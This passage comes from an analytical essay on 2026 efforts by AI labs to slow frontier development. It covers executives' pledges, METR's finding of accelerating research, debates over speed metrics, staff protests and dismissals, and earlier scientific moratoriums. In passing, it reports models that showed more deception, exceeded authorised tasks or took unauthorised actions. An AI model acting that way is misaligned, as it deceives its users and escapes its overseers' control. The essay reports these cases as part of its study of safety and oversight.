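Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went furthest. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", promised to admit outside evaluators as Anthropic had, and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This is the clearest statement by any of the four that something should come before winning. But he defined pacing as progress that is "slower than it otherwise could be", and outsiders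 don't know how fast OpenAI could otherwise go.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

The four leading labs agreed to slow down but didn't specify by how much, by what date or how compliance would be tested. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, thought the moment could still change what the industry admires. He suggested judging AI companies the way we judge airlines, which succeed by arriving on time and not crashing. That would be a real change of values, but airlines also have regulators who can ground their planes.

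On the same day, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He had given the interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, though people took his announcement as part of the agreement. Gibson reports that a week earlier OpenAI had also delayed launching its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. The agreement did not cause these decisions, though they may reflect the same worries that moved Amodei.

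Postponing a share sale is costly for a company that needs money for computing capacity, so it is better evidence than a social media post. But a company might also postpone a sale because it expects a better price later. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale that autumn, at $83 a share.

### Sacks's dare and Trump's reply

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, spent the Saturday warning that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Late that night, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

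Sacks's dare is a fair request for action, but he is wrong to infer insincerity from inaction. In the assurance game, a sincere lab that expects its rivals to go fast would also fail to act. Acting would be stronger evidence of sincerity than inaction is of insincerity, since a cynical lab has little reason to give up an advantage voluntarily.

Other critics made the charge of self-interest in more detail. Trent (2026) argued in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", because rules written by the leaders could keep competitors out. Karpf noted that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing its share sale. When the two companies published further proposals in November, users were scornful. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them", 2026) takes its title from one user's comment. Another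 commenter thought both companies wanted federal protection before they had to face Google, free models and China.

The legislation Amodei later outlined would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so its costs would fall first on Anthropic and its closest rivals. It would also let a government agency or a licensed tester block a company's internal training. Few executives would ask for that power merely to hinder smaller firms. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the same costs with less money to pay them, so the proposal could protect the leading companies as well as make AI safer.

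President Trump's first response was hostile: the Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His administration nevertheless obtained the voluntary White House accord later that month, and Amodei credits it with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

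This mattered because Amodei had said that some useful kinds of coordination between companies would need government support. By the end of November, the government had allowed the labs to make promises, but no law required them to keep those promises.

### What the labs did next

OpenAI acted first. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

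OpenAI held the model back when a lab that only wanted to be first might have released it, but it also had a commercial reason to wait, because business customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces but scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The extra weeks seem mostly to have brought OpenAI back to its previous standard.

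Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. A week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Two months after the agreement, the best public models were ahead of the earlier trend. The companies may still have kept their word, because frontier models take months to build and much of the work on these had probably been done by 12 September. Amodei had also said that "progress will still seem fast". But a promise to slow down is very hard for rivals to check if a company can keep it and still release record-breaking models.

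Amodei announced the most specific steps on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. As well as pausing general releases, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It was moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security, including several of its most senior capability leads. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

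The 14-day wait is a much shorter version of one Amodei wants in law. He proposes that the legal wait initially last 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency could extend it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is scathing about the offer. If it takes six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, the waits add up to 84 days.

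The wait is meant to restrain the acceleration of AI progress. Suppose a lab produces a new generation of models every four months and is progressing twice as fast as it used to. To return to its old pace, it would have to add four months to each generation. A 14-day wait would add about an eighth of that, and the real effect would be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. A 90-day wait would provide up to three-quarters of the slowdown needed.

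Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. His side uses the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, argued against SURA that autumn, and the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin answered him. The dispute is about whether a lone stop would achieve anything, and a person who fully shares Häggström's values can still think that it wouldn't.

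### Twice as fast

On 5 November, METR published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing around fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

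Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the main measurement behind this, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

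ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's appeal. The dates weaken the apparent case for hypocrisy. METR measured about a year of progress, and its staff left Anthropic on 29 October, less than seven weeks after the essay. Amodei had also given this acceleration as his first reason for pacing. The estimate therefore supports his diagnosis, but does not show whether Anthropic slowed down after he made it.

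A doubling of the pace is also one of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

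By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). When the uncertainty is this wide, a company can for months honestly hold the convenient view that it has not met its own threshold, which is a serious weakness in any promise that depends on meeting one.

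METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows that outsiders with access to a lab may learn much more than they can publish. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That precaution is equally sensible for a lab that wants to slow the race and one that wants to win it. OpenAI, meanwhile, has to take METR's word for the conclusion without seeing the redacted evidence.

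### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters are exaggerating the acceleration. Many of them rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

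For 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He blames the way researchers build benchmarks, because they choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

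Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that a doubling on benchmarks means a doubling in useful research. METR partly agrees, since it limited its own conclusion to well-specified tasks. But Naam's data are about OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, which may be ahead of them. Ability can also be low and still grow fast, since a horizon that rises from 3 minutes to 12 has quadrupled. And METR based its judgement on internal evidence that was redacted, so Naam could not see it. He calls the redactions irresponsible and wants labs to compete on transparency, as OpenAI and Google have begun to do.

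If Naam is right, the danger is less urgent and a short delay would help less. The labs would still be obliged to keep their promise, but they would have agreed to slow something they could not yet measure.

### Agreeing on a speedometer

Five days after his essay appeared, Amodei's company set out its own ways of tracking the pace (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often convert the average loss *L*, in natural logarithms, to perplexity, which is *e* to the power *L*. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions of the next piece of text are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

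Pachocki suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The limits would give labs the kind of agreed line that Barrett and Dannenberg's players lacked.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, which labs rarely do. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A limit on loss would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Labs could also use the wait to invent better training methods.

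*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Loss is also hard to compare across labs because each divides text into units in its own way and tests on its own data, so labs would need a common test before they could set a meaningful common limit.

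Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that the two companies therefore agree that they should share data, but still differ over how to measure speed and when to slow down. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, well before their chief executives announced the shared aim. Their disagreement is a reasonable one between scientists. But each company would also benefit from a measure that restrained its rival first, and it isn't clear from the public debate how far this affects its position.

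### Sincerity, conditions and strategy

The agreement could have reflected a real shared value without a mechanism for acting on it. It could also have been a conditional promise whose condition nobody met, or strategic talk meant to win favourable rules and good publicity. These explanations lead to different predictions about what a lab will do.

| Situation | Shared value without a mechanism | Conditional promise | Strategic talk |
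|---|---|---|---|
| **No rival has acted** | Takes affordable steps alone and works on a mechanism | Waits | Waits, but keeps making statements |
| **A rival accepts a limit that outsiders can check** | Matches it quickly | Matches it if the terms are the same | Finds a new objection |
| **Congress considers a strict law** | Supports it even where it hurts | Supports it if it binds every rival | Supports the parts that hurt others |
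| **The lab gains a clear lead** | Spends some of it on safety | Keeps it until others commit | Extends it |

So far we have evidence mainly on the first row. Anthropic moved staff and delayed training with no sign that a rival had agreed to do the same, which pure strategy doesn't explain well. But its larger offer is conditional, and the rise in its shares suggests that moving staff and delaying training did the company little harm. OpenAI gave up an October release and published data that could help a competitor. For Musk and Hassabis, we have little evidence beyond an endorsement.

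Amodei's position on the 60-to-90-day wait is fairly close to a conditional promise, but the September agreement as a whole is not. A conditional promise has to specify who must do what, and nobody specified that on 12 September, so no lab could have triggered another's obligation by acting first. The best explanation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's behavior is that their leaders care enough about the danger to accept delays of weeks, but too much about their position to go further alone. We would expect this behavior in an assurance game. As long as the labs are giving up this little, we would also expect it from companies that wanted to look responsible with the least possible sacrifice.

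A larger test would show whether Anthropic's condition for adopting a longer wait is genuine or a bluff. If OpenAI adopted a 60-day wait and let evaluators confirm it, Anthropic would have to match it or explain why not. Anthropic could also specify now which companies would have to adopt the longer wait first, and what proof it would accept. That would be evidence that the condition is genuine, because only a lab that was bluffing would have a reason to keep it vague.

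The labs' own records would be better evidence of the agreement's effect than their public statements. Each lab has training schedules, staffing plans and computing budgets from before and after 12 September. The agreement changed something if the later plans shift computing from capability to safety or postpone models that had passed their tests, but not if only the wording of press releases changed. Embedded evaluators could make that comparison, provided the companies let them publish the results.

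## What researchers have done on the strength of their own values

A lab needs people to carry out its plans, and those people can refuse. Joy, Ng and the Asilomar organisers all addressed researchers and engineers as a community. Members of that community have since used petitions, open letters and resignations to try to change what AI companies do.

### What researchers fear

Researchers disagree about what to fear most about AI. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 of them in over 90 countries. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that human extinction was not their main worry.

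Researchers give more alarming answers when asked directly about extinction. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. The two surveys are compatible, because people can think a disaster is unlikely and worry more about existing problems.

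Researchers' opinions about how fast AI should progress may be shifting. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, about 35% wanted slower progress over the next five years and 38% wanted faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differed, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

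Researchers agree most widely on a general duty. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a view that safety researchers, academics and industry staff all tended to share. Only 17% thought safety work slows progress and wastes time. But being concerned doesn't require a researcher to turn down a project or miss a deadline.

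Field also interviewed 25 researchers from labs and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. One said that leaders at their company raised such worries themselves. Another said that anyone who did so in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), however, academics were more likely than the British public to say that companies should need creators' permission to train on their work, while industry researchers were more permissive than the public.

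Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a similar version of the remark. If he is right, the people with the most power over a lab's pace are also the most concerned, so a lack of concern doesn't explain the race.

### Google and Project Maven

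In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. Nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts.

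That June, Google said it would let the contract expire the following year, and published the list of forbidden applications that it withdrew in 2025. The employees' shared value had changed the company's decision, though Google kept the option of other military work. The contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, and the company had more to lose if engineers left. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

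### Letters from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include every key developer. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had set up xAI earlier that month. None of the leading labs announced a pause in response. Most of the signers didn't work at those labs, so they couldn't put pressure on them by refusing to work.

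Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "right to warn" letter of June 2024. They asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

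OpenAI had already given up enforcing such promises in May, after journalists exposed them, so the letter didn't cause that change. In 2025, California passed a law protecting frontier-lab employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter may have helped by showing legislators what staff needed, but a law was needed to make the protection binding.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer. No lab gave up the goal, and Microsoft announced its superintelligence team two weeks later.

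In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the demands the Pentagon was making of their rival Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The employees warned that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

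This is almost exactly the assurance game, and the signers were trying to supply the missing confidence. But they had no control over which contracts their companies signed. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that week. It said the agreement contained similar limits, and it tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later after public and internal criticism. The staff may have helped improve the terms, but they did not get the companies to act together.

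*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, was easier for executives to accept because it asked only for tools to pace AI, so they could support pacing without slowing down. On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and 394 people from OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Sam Altman and other leaders then voiced support for pacing, CBS News reported in *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

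John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. This is useful to labs that doubt one another, but a signature shows only what the signer thinks should exist.

### A resignation at Anthropic

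Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. In a public post, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, Anthropic is racing partly because its staff share a concern about catastrophe.

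Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's case as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. It differed from the others because people still working at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

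Coxon could also say that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested (become his to keep), though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up money makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, though it doesn't make his forecast correct.

Within a week, the heads of the leading labs had called for a slower pace. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention after Coxon's post, which the executives' statements then increased. Coxon probably affected the timing of those statements more than their substance. OpenAI's leaders had voiced alarm days earlier, and hours before the resignation its vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had wondered in public whether things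 were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Nolan reports that both labs had already paused some training, partly because of growing concern about the risks, while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

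### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the writing of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

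OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers over a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the company, they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) adds in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

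The three researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had objected to her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which includes being able to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He said senior managers knew about the work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking to the press.

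Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in presenting themselves favourably. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from well-meaning staff, but rivals can hardly agree on safety limits unless somebody at each company is allowed to discuss them. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. Their request for clear rules on working with outside safety groups is reasonable whichever account is true, because without such rules a cautious employee will tell outsiders less than the company would have permitted.

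### What gives staff leverage

The strongest display of staff power at an AI lab came in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive. The board had dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because the company had little value without them. Many also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have let them sell their equity. The same employees could in principle have forced the company to slow down, but no comparable majority has threatened to leave over safety.

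Employees have leverage beyond their skills. They know things that regulators and customers don't, as Coxon did about the mood inside two labs. They can also damage a reputation the company relies on, especially at Anthropic, which recruits people by promising to be careful.

Equity works against all three. Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could value it at almost $2 trillion, according to Nolan. At that valuation, a researcher's 0.001% stake would be worth almost $20 million. A researcher waiting for shares to vest has a strong reason to stay quiet, although one who already holds them can more easily afford to leave.

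Confidentiality can keep people quiet even after they leave a lab. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* ("Top AI researchers are leaving one after another", 2026) discusses New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It reports that companies may tie departing employees' vested equity to a promise not to disparage the company. Many of the eight had joined knowing the risks, but later lost confidence in leaders who listened and promised changes but didn't make them. Some former lab employees now work on independent auditing, where they can still use what they know.

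If the most worried people resign, they also leave behind a staff that is less worried on average. The effect of a resignation depends on the person's job. Losing someone like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, might slow a lab slightly, while losing a safety researcher might only make it less careful.

AI is making staff easier to replace. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. The engineers could fully delegate up to a fifth of their work to Claude, and one spoke of coming to work "to put myself out of a job". If AI doubles what each researcher can do, a lab could lose half its researchers and still work at its old pace. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at the top companies worry more about automating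 their own job than any other. The few people who supervise the AI may be harder to replace.

So far, staff have had most success when they asked one company to give up something specific that it could do without, and when they could withhold work that the company needed. All of these conditions held when Google staff protested against Project Maven. The 2023 pause letter met none of them, because it asked every lab to give up its place in the race, and most of the people who signed it worked elsewhere and so had no work to withhold from the labs.

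Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model is harder to classify. Six days before the announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models were safe to release. Parekh, discussing that report, adds that some of the debate was about whether to train new models at all. Anthropic's management then postponed both release and training for at least several weeks. Staff opinion may well have contributed, but concern for the company's reputation may have too.

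### What a licence would add

Doctors and some engineers have a protection that AI researchers lack, because only licensed people may legally do certain work. In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people, and Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for their design. The main American code for professional engineers requires them to put public safety first and to notify the authorities if somebody overrules them in a way that endangers life.

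Computing has ethical codes too, and the largest professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery, can expel a member who breaks its code. But programmers can work without being members. Most American engineers in manufacturing can also work without a licence, so AI researchers are less unusual than they seem when compared with doctors.

Refusal is more effective when the employer can't proceed without a licensed person. In 2006, a federal judge told California that it could execute Michael Morales by its usual method only if an anaesthetist made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed to take part but withdrew on ethical grounds hours before the execution, and the state had to call it off. Medical ethics had opposed doctors' participation for years, but that shared value hadn't stopped executions because prisons could use other staff. Under the judge's condition, other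 staff could not replace the anaesthetist.

A law could do something similar in AI by requiring a licensed evaluator to approve each large training run or release. A lab couldn't simply replace an evaluator who refused, because the next one would also risk losing their licence if they approved. But licensing boards judge people against established practice, and Marks says researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A board would therefore struggle to say which models an evaluator should have rejected. It could still punish an evaluator who hid a failed test or approved a model before the required tests were finished.

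## Where other fields restrained themselves and where they did not

Like AI researchers, the physicists and biologists who tried to hold back dangerous work in their fields had no professional licence to lose, but some of them succeeded. Companies in the chemical, nuclear and banking industries have also promised to restrain themselves, with very different results.

### Physicists and the chain reaction

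The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could be used in bombs. In early 1939, after chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms, he urged physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

By mid-March, Fermi and Szilard had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought scientists had a duty to publish, but he accepted a majority vote against publishing, and the group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would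 delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share copies privately. Leading British physicists and another American group, in Washington, agreed.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris was the only other group doing similar experiments, and in April it refused to join the pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money for research on nuclear power. A news report had also wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the same result. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to an American letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. The team's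 doubts that others would keep to the pact are what we would expect in an assurance game.

The French soon published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard tried again in 1940. He held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded others to do the same. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This low absorption makes carbon suitable as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged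 for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results, without government involvement.

The physicists had more to fear by then, because France was falling. Breit's plan also required less trust than the 1939 pact. An editor could stop any paper, and Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the withheld research.

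The physicists restricted publication but carried on with the research, and many went on to build the bomb as fast as they could. Szilard had argued in 1939 that staying silent would not put Columbia at a disadvantage even if Joliot published, because Columbia would know his results and he would not know Columbia's. Secrecy may help a lab gain on its rivals, but slowing its work usually makes it lose ground. So the success of the 1940 publication restrictions is better evidence that scientists can keep knowledge from an enemy than that they can slow down.

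### A moratorium on gene splicing

In the 1970s, biologists postponed experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining genes from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had been working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. He put off further experiments after a colleague warned him that the DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

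Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered recombinant DNA techniques and were restricting their own field. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

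According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. That is hard to confirm, because nobody inspected the laboratories. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers drafted their own principles in 2017, and most voted to resume the work under strict rules.

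The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. They matched the precautions to the danger. The safest experiments required only ordinary good practice, while the most hazardous required airlocks and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding grants.

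Biologists gave up little under the moratorium compared with what an AI lab would give up in a long pause. The moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments, it would probably end at a planned meeting, and no company yet had a product to sell. But competition caused trouble later. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a group at Harvard to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

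Experience soon suggested that the dangers were small, and the NIH relaxed its rules. The biologists therefore never had to keep up a burdensome restraint for decades, as they might have if the hazard had been real.

### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In December 2015, scientists at a summit organised by the American, British and Chinese academies discussed heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. The organisers concluded that using it to make babies would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Nobody had the job of checking whether scientists everywhere complied.

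The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had objected privately, but none had publicly warned about them. A Chinese court later found that He Jiankui and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and that a third edited child had been born. It sentenced him to three years in prison.

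The wording of the norm had also allowed for exceptions. In 2017, a committee of the American academies had said that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight, and He Jiankui cited its report in support of his project. Most researchers thought he had plainly failed to meet its conditions.

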